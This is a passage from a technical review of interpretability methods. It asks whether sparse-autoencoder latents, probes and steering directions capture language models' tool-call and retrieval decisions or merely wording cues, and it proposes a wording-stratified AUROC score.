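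The flips are also weaker evidence than the probes of when the model decides. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the direction before the reasoning, but they added it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so the steering could have worked by influencing the reasoning at every step. That would fit with Qwen3-4B's lower flip rates when reasoning was off, between 18% and 29% at the strongest setting.

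### When the source of the prompt predicts the action

The BFCL set has a serious weakness, which is that the source of a prompt is correlated with the model's action. Esakkiraja and colleagues built the set by joining two subsets of the leaderboard. In the Simple subset, the available tool fits the request, while in the Irrelevance subset, the tools do not. A model that behaves sensibly therefore calls a tool on most Simple prompts and on few Irrelevance prompts.

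A short calculation shows how much this could matter. For a yes-or-no property that holds on a share $p$ of the calls and a share $q$ of the other trials, the AUROC formula with ties reduces to

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{p - q}{2}$$

Suppose there are 500 prompts in each subset, and the model calls a tool on 90% of the Simple prompts and 10% of the others. Then 90% of the calls come from Simple prompts, as do 10% of the trials without a call, so a readout that only detected the subset would score 0.90. If the model behaved as intended on 95% of each subset, the same readout would score 0.95. Cross-validation would not lower these scores, because every fold contains both subsets.

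When2Call mixes its prompts more thoroughly, but it has a milder version of the problem. Its no-call examples include requests with missing details and requests that none of the tools can handle. A probe could raise its score a lot by detecting those situations, or just an empty tool list.

Steering partly answers this, because it changes the action while the prompt stays the same. But it is still unclear what the direction represents. In one example, the user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it cannot play songs. When steered towards a tool call, it reasons that the user must want the volume tool and sets the volume to 100. In another example, steering away from a call leads the model to decide that a request for a salon in Pleasanton is incomplete because it doesn't name the state.

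Two language models sorted the steered responses by how they differed from the originals. When steering pushed Qwen3-4B into a call on When2Call, the two models chose the same category for 58 responses, and in 53 of those Qwen3-4B had invented facts, parameter values or user intentions. Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret this as the model justifying a decision it had already made. The examples fit equally well with the direction tracking the situation rather than the choice. It may represent a judgement that the tools suit the request and the request is complete, which then leads to the call.

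### Needing a tool and calling one

To separate a model's choice from its situation, we need trials in which the two disagree. Cheng and colleagues gave four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator, and 817 factual questions from TruthfulQA with a search tool. The model's need for the tool and its use of the tool disagreed on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems, depending on the model, and on 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

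Their counts for arithmetic show how badly need predicts the action.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed the calculator and called it | 438 | 526 |
| Needed it but did not call | 140 | 1,559 |
| Did not need it but called | 1,526 | 600 |
| Did not need it and did not call | 1,896 | 1,315 |

Qwen3-8B called the calculator 1,964 times but needed it for only 22% of those calls. It also needed the calculator on 7% of the problems where it did not call. A latent that tracked need perfectly would therefore predict the action with an AUROC of only about 0.58. For Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROC would be about 0.46, because the model needed the calculator slightly more often when it did not call. On data like these, a latent with an AUROC of 0.9 for calling must be tracking something other than need.

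Cheng and colleagues could nonetheless predict the action with linear probes. They trained one set of probes to predict need and another to predict the action, at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question. They scored both sets with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guesses unrelated to the labels and 1 for perfect predictions. The action probes scored 0.4 or more on held-out questions across wide ranges of layers and tokens in nearly every model. The need probes also did well on arithmetic, but less well on TruthfulQA.

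The two kinds of probe use different directions. In some middle layers the directions partly line up, especially for the Qwen models on arithmetic. In the late layers at the last token, which feed most directly into the model's next word, they are nearly perpendicular. This gives some support to the view that the model represents the action separately from the need for it, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Two probes with perpendicular directions can also make similar predictions if the activations along those directions are correlated.

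A more practical test supports the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues used the need probe's output to force or block Qwen3-8B's calls on held-out arithmetic problems, which reduced disagreement between need and action from 41.58% to 9.42%. The activations contained usable information about need that the model's choices did not reflect.

These results rule out need as an explanation for the action probes, but they don't rule out wording. The arithmetic problems differ in length, operators and parentheses, and a model may call the calculator whenever a problem contains a long multiplication, whether or not it could solve the problem unaided. A latent that activates on long multiplications could then predict the calls very well.

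### One direction for many tools

If the model represents the choice itself, the same direction should work across different questions and tools. Chen, Siu and colleagues looked for such a direction in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026). They offered models a search tool, a calculator and a Python tool, with a prompt that allowed tool use but did not require it. They then ranked a few thousand questions by the probability that the model's first token would be the tool-call marker, and subtracted the average activation for the lowest-ranked questions from the average for the highest-ranked. Factual, mathematical and text-manipulation questions made up similar shares of the highest-ranked group, so the direction is unlikely to represent just one of those subjects.

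Adding twice this direction at one layer of Qwen3-4B raised the call rate from 7% to 82%, and subtracting it brought the rate to zero. In four other models, including versions of Gemma and gpt-oss, adding the model's own direction brought the rate to 100%, and subtracting it brought the rate to zero. The Qwen3-4B direction also worked on six tools that Chen and colleagues left out when computing it, including email, weather and translation. For five of the six, it lowered the log-probability of the marker more than a direction computed for that tool alone did.

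Without steering, Qwen3-4B was about equally likely to search on questions about famous and obscure subjects. Positive steering added searches mostly on the obscure questions. The direction seems to act like a lowered threshold for searching, with the model's knowledge still affecting which questions cross it.

The encoding is only approximately linear. Chen and colleagues also tried clamping, which sets every activation's component along the direction to the same value for all questions. As they raised that value, Gemma's call rate rose from 1% to 100%, but Qwen3-4B's rose only from 1% to 16%, even at three standard deviations above the average. They suggest that clamping erases differences between questions that the model also uses. Clamping may also have changed the activations less than adding twice the direction did.

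The method is also biased by design, because it selects questions by the probability of the marker. The resulting direction may therefore represent writing the marker rather than choosing to call. The method's best layers in Qwen3-4B were 21 to 24 out of 36, some way before the output, which makes it more plausible that the direction represents the choice but doesn't prove it.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tested a similar worry about which tool a model calls. They compared their steering directions with directions that only raise the score of the target tool's name. The name-raising directions switched at least as many calls as the steering directions in the last layer, but the steering directions switched more in the middle layers of three models, so part of the choice between tools comes before the choice of word.

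In the same study, a sentence encoder, a separate model that sees only the user's request, identified the required tool about as well as the activations did. High accuracy at reading the tool from activations may therefore show only that they contain the subject of the request, and not the model's choice.

### A transcoder feature for calls

The evidence so far concerns whole directions. Gong and colleagues examined single units, using their pairs of coding prompts in which verbs like "write" lead to a call and verbs like "discuss" lead to a direct answer. They studied Qwen3-8B in most detail, using 300 pairs to find the mechanism and 200 to test it.

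They first found where in the model the choice could be changed. At layer 24, they copied the activation at the last prompt token from each "write"-type prompt into its partner, and the model switched to a call on every held-out pair. They then averaged the differences between partners' activations to get a single vector. Adding it produced a call on every held-out "discuss"-type prompt, and subtracting it from the "write"-type prompts removed every call.

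The vector captures more than the instruction verbs. Gong and colleagues subtracted it on 160 requests that led to calls but contained no instruction verb, such as questions beginning "Is it true that", and this stopped 93.1% of the calls. In long simulated support conversations with between 16 and 43 tools, adding the vector turned 70.0% of text replies into calls, while a random vector of the same length turned none. Subtracting it was less effective there, stopping 36.7% of calls.

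To break the mechanism into units, they used transcoders. Where an SAE rebuilds its own input, a transcoder takes in what one component of the model reads and predicts what that component writes. Here the component is the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx b + \sum_f a_f(x)\, w_f$$

Like an SAE, a transcoder gives a sparse list of units that can be ranked with the same scores. An SAE latent in the residual stream describes something present at that point, whichever earlier part of the model put it there. A transcoder feature instead describes one step of computation, in which the MLP adds the vector $w_f$ to the residual stream when its input contains a certain pattern. If the model made its choice in an earlier layer, an SAE latent could show it even where the local MLP did nothing.

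Feature 109925 in layer 34 pushes the model towards the tool-call marker. Its average activation was 124 on the "write"-type prompts and 68 on the "discuss"-type ones. For each of the 200 held-out pairs, Gong and colleagues set the feature's activation on the "discuss"-type prompt to its value on the paired "write"-type prompt, and changed nothing else.

| Change to the "discuss"-type prompts | Share that led to a call |
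|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| Restore a control feature | 6.5% |
| Restore feature 109925 | 37.0% |
| Restore the whole layer-34 MLP output | 41.0% |

The feature accounts for most of the effect the whole MLP could have at this point. Its activation also responds to the model's internal state when the words stay fixed. When Gong and colleagues added the layer-24 vector to the "discuss"-type prompts, the feature's average activation rose from 68 to 126, about its level before real calls. The verb was still "discuss", so the activation of a feature that responded only to the verb could not have changed.

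But the feature also responds to formatting. It activates most strongly at boundaries in tool descriptions, where one part of the structured format ends and another begins. It sits two layers from the end of a 36-layer model and pushes the output towards the marker, so it may carry out an earlier choice by starting the required format. It looks at least as much like a next-word latent as a decision latent. It also stays at more than half its usual strength when the model does not call a tool, so its activity alone is weak evidence of a decision to call one.

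The features closer to the point where the choice forms have the opposite problem, because they affect the choice but may be wording latents that the model uses in making it. Gong and colleagues found five in layers 20 to 23 that are more active on the "discuss"-type prompts and push against a call. Removing the contributions of all five raised the call rate on those prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%, while the rate was 2.5% after removing random features from the same layers. However, those prompts differ from their partners only by a verb, so the difference in activity could come from the wording.

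In a separate test, the effect of a verb depended on the available tool. With a file-writing tool, "write" led to a call on 100% of requests and "review" on 4%. With a tool for submitting reviews, "write" led to a call on 34% and "review" on 100%. A fixed list of words that trigger calls could not produce that pattern. The test recorded only call rates, but measuring a latent's activation on the same four kinds of prompt would be a good way to tell whether the latent follows the verb or the action.

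### SAE latents for two retrieval decisions

In *Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ranked SAE latents for two decisions Llama-3.1-8B makes when given a question and a retrieved document, which may or may not contain the answer. The first is whether to answer from the document or from memory. The second is whether to answer from the document or decline by writing "Unknown", as the prompt instructs when the document has no relevant information.

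They labelled the trials by behaviour. An answer counted as coming from memory if it was the same with and without the document and did not appear in the document. It counted as coming from the document if adding the document changed the answer and the new answer appeared in it. They took 500 trials of each kind and recorded every latent in every layer at the last prompt token.

Xin and colleagues scored each latent by the share of target trials on which it is active minus the share of comparison trials on which it is active. If every non-zero activation is replaced by 1, this score equals the mean difference, and the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the score. They counted a latent as highly ranked if its score was above 0.3 in either direction, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.65 on those simplified activations. Very few latents met this threshold. About 88% scored exactly zero, and 99% of the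 rest were within 0.2 of zero.

Xin and colleagues found that which latents scored highly depended heavily on the number of trials. They drew three random samples of each size and measured the overlap between two lists of latents as the number in both divided by the number in at least one. For latents that scored above 0.4 for declining, the average overlap was only 0.13 with 100 trials of each kind, so a top latent from one experiment of that size may well be missing from the next. The overlap rose to 0.64 with 500 trials of each kind and 0.76 with 1,000.

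Steering with the top latents changed both decisions. Xin and colleagues amplified one latent at a time on 300 new questions and compared the results with randomly chosen latents from the same layer. Some of the top latents made the model use the document nearly 100% of the time, whether it would otherwise have answered from memory or declined. On average, the top latents did better than random ones in all four directions of change. The most effective ones were mainly in the early and middle layers.

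The trials have the same flaw as the BFCL set. Some documents contained the answer and others did not, and a model that follows its instructions declines mostly when the answer is missing. A latent for "this document answers the question" would rank highly, and amplifying it would also change the model's behaviour. Xin and colleagues could have checked for this by scoring the latents only on trials where the document lacked the answer, comparing those where the model declined with those where it answered anyway.

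They did test directly for next-word latents. They took eleven latents that had each made the model decline more than 90% of the time, and changed the instruction so that the model should decline by writing "NULL" instead of "Unknown". The success rate of the six latents from layers 22 to 31 fell to about 0%, while the five from layers 12 to 19 did much better. In one example, amplifying a layer-15 latent made the model write "NULL", as instructed, while amplifying a layer-29 latent made it write "Unknown", which was no longer in the instructions.

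Writing "Unknown" is still a way of declining, so a success rate of 0% overstates the failure of the later latents. But steering with a decision latent should make the model decline in whatever word the prompt specifies, and steering with the later latents did not. The early latents passed this test, which makes them stronger candidates for decision latents than a high ranking alone would. All eleven latents ranked highly and steered well under the original wording, and only changing one word of the prompt distinguished the early ones from the later ones.

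## The case that a high-scoring latent tracks wording

An SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation on every token, and much of the difference between tokens' activations comes from the word itself and the words around it. Many latents therefore track wording, and these make up most of the candidates in a search for latents that separate two groups of texts. If a word is much more common in one group, a latent for that word will rank highly.

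*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 random latents from an SAE trained in the usual way, one token at a time, on Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Only 17.2% passed a test for a stable meaning that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern, could explain. The rest may not all track wording, since some may have no coherent meaning, but a latent for one particular decision would still be rare.

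The most thorough test of the wording view looked at reasoning rather than tool calls. Several studies had compared step-by-step reasoning with other text and took the latents that differed most between the two to represent reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that reasoning text is also full of words like "wait", "but" and "let", so the same comparison would also select a latent for the word "wait".

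### Why sparse coding favours a recurring cue

Ma and colleagues start with a simplified model of the activations on reasoning text. One part is a cue that is always the same, such as "wait". The other part varies, because there are many ways to express the same reasoning:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of the cue, and $g$ is a random vector spread evenly over $k-1$ directions perpendicular to $v_1$ and to each other. The average squared length of $g$ is 1, so $a$ and $b$ set the strengths of the two parts.

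They then assume that the SAE already has exactly these $k$ directions, so that anything it loses is due to the sparsity penalty. Because the directions are perpendicular, the earlier calculation of the activation that minimises the loss applies to each one separately. For the cue it gives

$$z_1 = \max(a - \lambda/2,\ 0)$$

The varying part has a typical strength of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ along each of its directions. The more directions there are, the more of these strengths fall below $\lambda/2$, where the SAE drops them. The theorem limits how much of the varying part survives on average, measured by squared length:

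$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\Big] \le b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. Suppose $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. The cue's latent has an activation of 0.9 however many other directions there are. The varying part keeps at most 48% of its squared length with 100 directions, 5.4% with 400 and 0.3% with 900. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs. With 50 active latents and 4,000 directions, their bound is about 25%.

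The theorem describes how a finished SAE encodes an activation, not how an SAE learns, and Ma and colleagues offer it only to motivate their experiments. It also assumes part of its conclusion. Since $g$ averages to zero, the average activation on reasoning text is just $a\,v_1$, so a plain difference of averages would point to the cue even without an SAE.

A more basic limitation for choices between two actions is that the theorem does not require $v_1$ to represent a word. If choosing to call a tool adds roughly the same vector to the activation each time, as the steering results for tool calls suggest, the SAE will keep that vector as readily as it keeps the vector for "wait". The theorem therefore supports the wording explanation over the behavioural one only when the behaviour has no stable direction.

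### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues define a genuine reasoning latent as one that is much more active on reasoning text than on other text, stays inactive on non-reasoning text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and stays active when the reasoning is reworded.

To find candidates, they compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 general web texts, each cut to 64 tokens. The reasoning texts came from either a set of hard mathematics problems with worked reasoning or a set of general questions. They took each latent's maximum activation in each text, ranked the latents by Cohen's $d$, and kept the top 100.

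Ma and colleagues next tested whether words alone can activate these candidates. For each latent, they found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning text. They inserted three of the top ten into 500 web texts and compared the latent's activation on those texts with its activation on 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, including putting them at the start, scattering them, and using two- or three-word sequences. They then categorized each latent by the largest effect across the eight.

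The table gives the thresholds and how many of the top 100 latents fall in each category. The main experiments cover 14 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a reasoning collection.

| Category | Effect of the inserted tokens | Range over 14 main configurations | One run ranked by AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d \ge 0.8$, $p < 0.01$ | 23–66 | 59 |
| Partially token-driven | $0.5 \le d < 0.8$, $p < 0.01$ | 6–16 | 18 |
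| Weakly token-driven | $0.2 \le d < 0.5$, $p < 0.05$ | 14–25 | 18 |
| Context-dependent | $d < 0.2$ or $p \ge 0.05$ | 10–55 | 5 |

The first three categories together contain the candidates whose activation rose with the inserted tokens. They make up between 45% and 90% of the candidates across 14 of the study's 22 configurations. The other eight configurations, six on three further models and two with different ranking scores, widen the range to between 43% and 96%.

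These totals include some small effects. For normally distributed activations, a $d$ of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.56 for distinguishing altered from unaltered texts. In the two Gemma-2 models, at most 8% of the candidates were in the strongest category, compared with at least 23% in the main experiments.

The AUROC run used layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct and the mathematics collection. Of the top 100 latents, 95 were token-driven to some degree, and none of the other five passed the later test with counterexamples. Ranking the same model's latents by Cohen's $d$ had given 90 token-driven latents, so using AUROC did not reduce their number. However, the 100 latents had an average AUROC of only 0.667, so the run is weaker evidence about a latent that scores above 0.9.

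Using each latent's maximum activation probably raised all these numbers, because a single word can determine the maximum. This makes latents that track wording more likely to enter the top 100 and to respond to the inserted tokens.

Comparing the two reasoning collections supports the same conclusion without relying on the insertion test. If the top latents represented reasoning in general, both collections should produce mostly the same ones. In the two Gemma-3 models, the top-100 lists from the two collections shared only 11 to 32 latents, depending on the model and layer. That overlap is far larger than expected by chance among 16,384 latents, but small enough to suggest that most of the candidates were specific to one collection's subject or style.

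### Counterexamples written by a language model

The context-dependent latents could still be following longer patterns of wording that three tokens do not reproduce. To test this, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro each latent's top tokens and most activating texts, and asked it to guess what the latent detects. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- text without reasoning that fits the guessed pattern, which counted if the latent's activation exceeded half its maximum on the reasoning texts
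- paraphrases of the most activating reasoning texts, which counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum

Gemini wrote five of each kind per round for up to ten rounds, stopping early once three of each had counted. It then judged whether the latent was genuine.

One latent in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct was highly active on a passage that multiplies 63 by 400 in two steps, first by 4 and then by 100. Gemini generated the hypothesis that the latent detects language about handling things one at a time, such as "separately" and "individually". The latent was also highly active on instructions for ironing a shirt that began with pressing the collars separately, but it was barely active on a paraphrase about shortcuts for multiplying large numbers.

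Ma and colleagues tested 248 context-dependent latents from the main experiments this way, and 126 from the other eight configurations. Gemini classified none of them as genuine.

The counterexamples vary in quality, and a critic could reject two of them. Planning how to iron a shirt step by step is arguably a simple kind of reasoning, and the paraphrase about multiplication describes a method without carrying out the steps. Finding three failures by searching for them is also much easier than showing that a latent often fails. The test doesn't measure an error rate, so a latent that is right on nearly all ordinary text could still fail it.

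### A "cryptographic keys" latent that predicts failure

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran a smaller experiment that is closer to tool calls, because they labeled each trial by what the model did and read the latents at the end of the prompt. They gave GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word here is "Mary". They picked the object at random from eight options, including "a drink", "a book" and "the keys".

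The model succeeded on 239 sentences and failed on 61. Moghadasi and Ghaderi averaged the activation of each of 24,576 latents over the last three tokens and ranked the latents by Cohen's $d$. The top latent had a $d$ of 2.93. Its activation averaged 10.28 on failures, about 56 times its average of 0.18 on successes. A public database of latents labels it as detecting cryptographic keys.

Their first interpretation was that the word "keys" made the model represent encryption, which then interfered with its tracking of the names. But the latent was active on the 45 prompts that contained "the keys" and essentially silent on the rest, and those prompts account for most of the failures:

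| | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with "the keys" | 42 | 3 |
| Other prompts | 19 | 236 |

These counts are enough to work out the latent's AUROC, if we assume it is equally active on all 45 "keys" prompts and silent everywhere else. Pairing each failure with each success gives 61 × 239 = 14,579 pairs. The failure has the higher activation in 42 × 236 = 9,912 of them. Another 42 × 3 = 126 pairs tie because the latent is active on both prompts, and 19 × 236 = 4,484 tie because it is silent on both. With ties counted as half,

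$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{9{,}912 + \tfrac{1}{2}(126 + 4{,}484)}{14{,}579} \approx 0.838$$

Moghadasi and Ghaderi report 0.839. The same assumption explains the factor of 56, because "The keys" appears in 68.9% of the failures and 1.26% of the successes, a ratio of about 55. Both scores therefore follow almost entirely from which prompts contain that phrase.

The phrase did affect the model, which failed on 93.3% of the "keys" prompts and 7.5% of the others. Since the objects were random, the link between the phrase and failure came from the model's own behaviour, not from the experiment's design. Labelling trials by behaviour and assigning words at random do not keep wording latents out of the ranking, because a latent for a word that changes the model's behaviour will also predict that behaviour.

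The latent itself does not seem to have caused the failures. With the latent set to zero, the model answered two of the 45 "keys" prompts correctly, compared with three before. Other latents or an earlier layer could still be responsible.

Which latent ranked first also depended on the random seed used to generate the prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tried five seeds, and the model failed on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts with each, but this latent ranked first with only one. The latents that ranked first with the other seeds had all been among the top five in the original ranking. A classifier that used the ten highest-ranked latents predicted failure no better than the top latent alone, which suggests that all ten were responding to much the same prompts.

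When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the "keys" prompts and repeated the analysis, the number of statistically significant latents fell from 146 to 5. Part of that drop is due to lower statistical power, since only 19 failures remained.

### Is the standard too strict?

One reply to Ma and colleagues is that their definition would exclude many useful latents. For example, the reference latent for Portuguese in *SAEScientist-Bench* was also active on English passages about the language, so it would fail the requirement to stay inactive on text that merely contains typical words. Many researchers would still call it a Portuguese latent.

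A latent may also respond to both a cue and the process that goes with it, and Ma and colleagues say their results do not rule this out. Suppose a latent has an activation of 3 on an ordinary "wait" and 8 on one that introduces a correction. The insertion test would classify it as token-driven, even though its activation strongly indicates whether the model is correcting itself.

Detecting such a latent requires comparing the same word in reasoning text and in other text, but the insertion test only compares web text with and without the word. In one configuration, Ma and colleagues found that the 100 candidates were about as active on average in the altered web text (549.8) as in reasoning text (558.3). However, every altered text contained tokens chosen to activate the latent, while many reasoning texts may have lacked them, so each occurrence could still activate the latent more strongly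 in reasoning text.

Another reply is that the problem lies in how researchers usually train SAEs. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on activations averaged over spans of 32 to 512 tokens instead of on single tokens. They then removed cue words such as "wait" and tested whether the latents could detect backtracking, where a model abandons one approach and tries another. An SAE trained to rebuild these averages detected 66% of the cases, while two SAEs trained on single tokens detected less than 5%.

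One of those two was a temporal SAE, which is designed to reduce this problem. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes SAEs in which some latents are trained to stay consistent across neighbouring tokens, and reports that those latents capture meaning and context while the rest capture syntax. In this case, the extra training did not help much once the cue words were removed.

These results support the wording view for ordinary SAEs, whose latents detected very little backtracking without the cue words. Sparsity doesn't fully explain this, because one SAE detected most of the cases with the same number of latents and the same average number active per input as the others. It isn't clear that averaging over a span would help with tool calls, where latents are usually read at a single token at the end of the prompt.

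### Steering beyond a list of keywords

If a latent represented only a keyword, steering with it should do little more than make that keyword likelier. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, directly compared steering with a latent to making a keyword likelier. They wanted to make two reasoning models, one of them Qwen3-8B, use particular strategies, such as backtracking or checking an answer by another method.

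They first selected latents whose decoder directions raise the scores of words associated with a strategy. They then steered with each latent and kept the one that most often produced the strategy on a small set of problems. As a baseline, they raised those words' scores directly, without a latent. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each altered continuation showed the strategy more clearly than the original.

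Steering with latents succeeded 76% of the time on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 41% for raising the keywords. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the rates were 87% and 49%. In one example, the model was testing values of $m$. Raising the keywords made it write "another", but it kept testing them, while steering with the latent made it look for a different approach.

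The effect extends beyond a short list of keywords, but it may still be an effect on wording. The main experiments steered at the models' last layer, where little or no computation remains before the model picks the next word. Adding a direction there mostly changes which words are likely, and it can make hundreds of suitable words more likely, whereas the keyword baseline did this for only a few. Steering Qwen3-8B at earlier layers, from about layer 20 onwards, also worked well. An effect on the reasoning itself is more plausible at those layers, but Fang and colleagues did not report the keyword baseline separately for them.

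The study also provides little evidence about latents ranked by activation, because Fang and colleagues chose latents by their effects on the output. For comparison, they selected an equal number with an older method, which picks latents that are more active on the keywords than on other words. Only 33% of those latents could steer one model's strategy and 27% could steer the other's, compared with 61% and 52% of the latents selected by their effect on keyword scores.

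Ma and colleagues ran their own small steering test with three top-ranked latents. Accuracy on AIME and GPQA stayed the same or fell, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%. A strong push in almost any direction can make a model less accurate, so this result is weak evidence about what the latents represent. The critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reports the results of both studies together. They are compatible, because adding a latent's direction can change how a model reasons even if the latent's activation follows a cue.

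### From reasoning text to choices read from the prompt

The percentages from Ma and colleagues should not be applied to tool calls, because their labels describe where a text came from, not what a model did after reading it. Mathematical reasoning also differs from web pages in subject, style and vocabulary, whereas two tool-call prompts can share their instructions, tool descriptions and format and differ only in the request. That leaves fewer wording differences for a latent to track. Single words also matter less when latents are read at the last token.

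Tool calling also differs from reasoning, since the choice to call a tool seems to have its own stable direction and reasoning may not. Some of the evidence for tool calls is also hard to explain by wording alone. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the activation of a transcoder feature rose to its usual level before calls while the verb in the prompt stayed the same.

The basic problem still applies, because it arises whenever wording and label are correlated. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) found it in dense linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last prompt token. The probes learned to distinguish test questions from ordinary user requests of matched length. When Devbunova rewrote user requests in the format of test questions, such as multiple choice, the probe at layer 24 classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting the requests in a formal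 academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout.

These probes used no SAE and took no maximum over tokens, so the problem can occur without either. The error rate fell to 7.2% when the training data included both kinds of prompt in both formats, which suggests that the activations also contained information about the kind of prompt. The study is only a partial parallel because the label was a property of the prompt, not a choice by the model.

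Inserting words to test a tool-call latent can also change the model's choice, a problem that doesn't arise with reasoning text. A web page is still a web page after "wait" is added, but adding "compute" to a request may lead the model to call the calculator when it would otherwise have answered directly. If the latent's activation then rises, it could be tracking either the word or the choice. The test is therefore informative only for requests that the model still answers directly after the insertion.

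## Does the score survive when wording is controlled?

Suppose a model with a calculator gets 100 multiplication problems worded like "Compute 38 × 47" and another 100 worded like "How much is 38 × 47?" It calls the calculator for 80 of the "compute" requests and 20 of the "how much" requests, and answers the rest directly. Latent W is active on every "compute" request and on nothing else. Latent X is active on 80% of the calls and 20% of the direct answers within each wording.

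| Trials | Number | Latent W active | Latent X active |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Compute", call | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| "Compute", direct answer | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| "How much", call | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| "How much", direct answer | 80 | 0 | 16 |

Each latent is active on 80 of the 100 calls and 20 of the 100 direct answers. If each latent always has the same activation value when active, both have an AUROC of 0.8, even though latent W only detects a word.

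Comparing trials only with others that share their wording distinguishes latents W and X. Latent W is active on every "compute" request, so every call ties with every direct answer and the AUROC is 0.5. It is inactive on every "how much" request, which also gives 0.5. Latent X has an AUROC of 0.8 within each wording.

### The stratified score

Let $C_s$ and $D_s$ be the calls and direct answers with wording $s$, and $n_{C_s}$ and $n_{D_s}$ their numbers. The stratified AUROC is

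$$\mathrm{AUROC}_i^{\text{strat}} = \frac{\sum_s \sum_{j \in C_s}\sum_{k \in D_s}\big(\mathbf{1}[a_{ij} > a_{ik}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_{ij} = a_{ik}]\big)}{\sum_s n_{C_s}\, n_{D_s}}$$

This is the average of the separate AUROCs for each wording, weighted by their numbers of pairs. The mean difference has a stratified form too:

$$\Delta_i^{\text{strat}} = \frac{\sum_s w_s\, \Delta_{i,s}}{\sum_s w_s}, \qquad w_s = \frac{n_{C_s}\, n_{D_s}}{n_{C_s} + n_{D_s}}$$

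where $\Delta_{i,s}$ is the mean difference among trials with wording $s$.

In the example, only 3,200 of the 10,000 pairs share a wording. In another 6,400 pairs, the call is a "compute" request and the direct answer is a "how much" request, and latent W always activates more on the call. Those pairs raised its pooled score to 0.8.

Stratifying can also raise a score. Suppose a latent's activation is 2 before calls and 1 before direct answers under "compute", and 4 and 3, respectively, under "how much". Its stratified AUROC is 1.0, but its pooled AUROC is only 0.36, because most calls follow "compute" prompts and most direct answers follow "how much" prompts. A researcher who stratifies only the latents that did well on pooled trials would miss this one, so it is better to rank all the latents by stratified score from the start.

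Controlling for wording makes the score noisier. For a latent with no ties and no relation to the choice, the standard deviation of AUROC rises from 0.041 to 0.051 in the example. If the model had called the calculator on 95 of the "compute" requests and 5 of the others, the standard deviation would be 0.094, and the highest AUROC among 16,384 such latents would be nearly 0.9 by chance. A wording under which the model always takes the same action contributes no pairs to the score.

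A latent with a stratified score of 0.8 may still track something other than the choice. Requests with the same template contain different numbers, so a latent that activates on difficult sums or long numbers could separate the calls from the direct answers within every wording.

### Why repeated runs of one prompt do not help

Running a single prompt many times keeps the wording fixed, but it can't show whether a latent tracks the choice before the model starts to write, because the activations at that point are the same in every run. If 100 random runs produce 60 calls and 40 direct answers, all 2,400 pairs of a call and a direct answer tie, so every latent scores exactly 0.5.

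Reading the activations at a later token doesn't solve the problem. After one generated token, the text contains the tool-call marker on some runs and an ordinary word on the others, so a latent that only detects the marker scores 1.0. If the model reasons before it acts, the activations of two runs differ only once their text differs.

Repeated runs are still useful for estimating the probability that the model makes a call, which can replace the yes-or-no label. For models whose first token settles the action, a single run gives this probability directly, as the probability of the marker. Another option is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the marker minus its raw score for the most likely ordinary word. It distinguishes better between prompts where a call is almost certain.

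With several paraphrases of each request, a latent's activation should be higher on the paraphrases that make a call more likely. Let $\ell_j$ be the logit difference for prompt $j$, and let $N$ be the number of pairs of paraphrases of the same request with different logit differences. The share of pairs that the latent orders correctly is

$$G_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_r \sum_{\substack{j,k \in r \\ \ell_j > \ell_k}} \Big(\mathbf{1}[a_{ij} > a_{ik}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_{ij} = a_{ik}]\Big)$$

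where $r$ runs over the requests. Suppose three paraphrases of one sum lead to a call with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. A latent with activations of 5, 3 and 0 scores 1.0. A latent for the sum's difficulty has the same activation on all three and scores 0.5. But a latent for the word "compute" scores 0.83 if that word appears only in the first paraphrase, because it orders two of the pairs correctly and ties on the third. This score therefore controls for the situation, and the stratified score is still necessary to control for wording.

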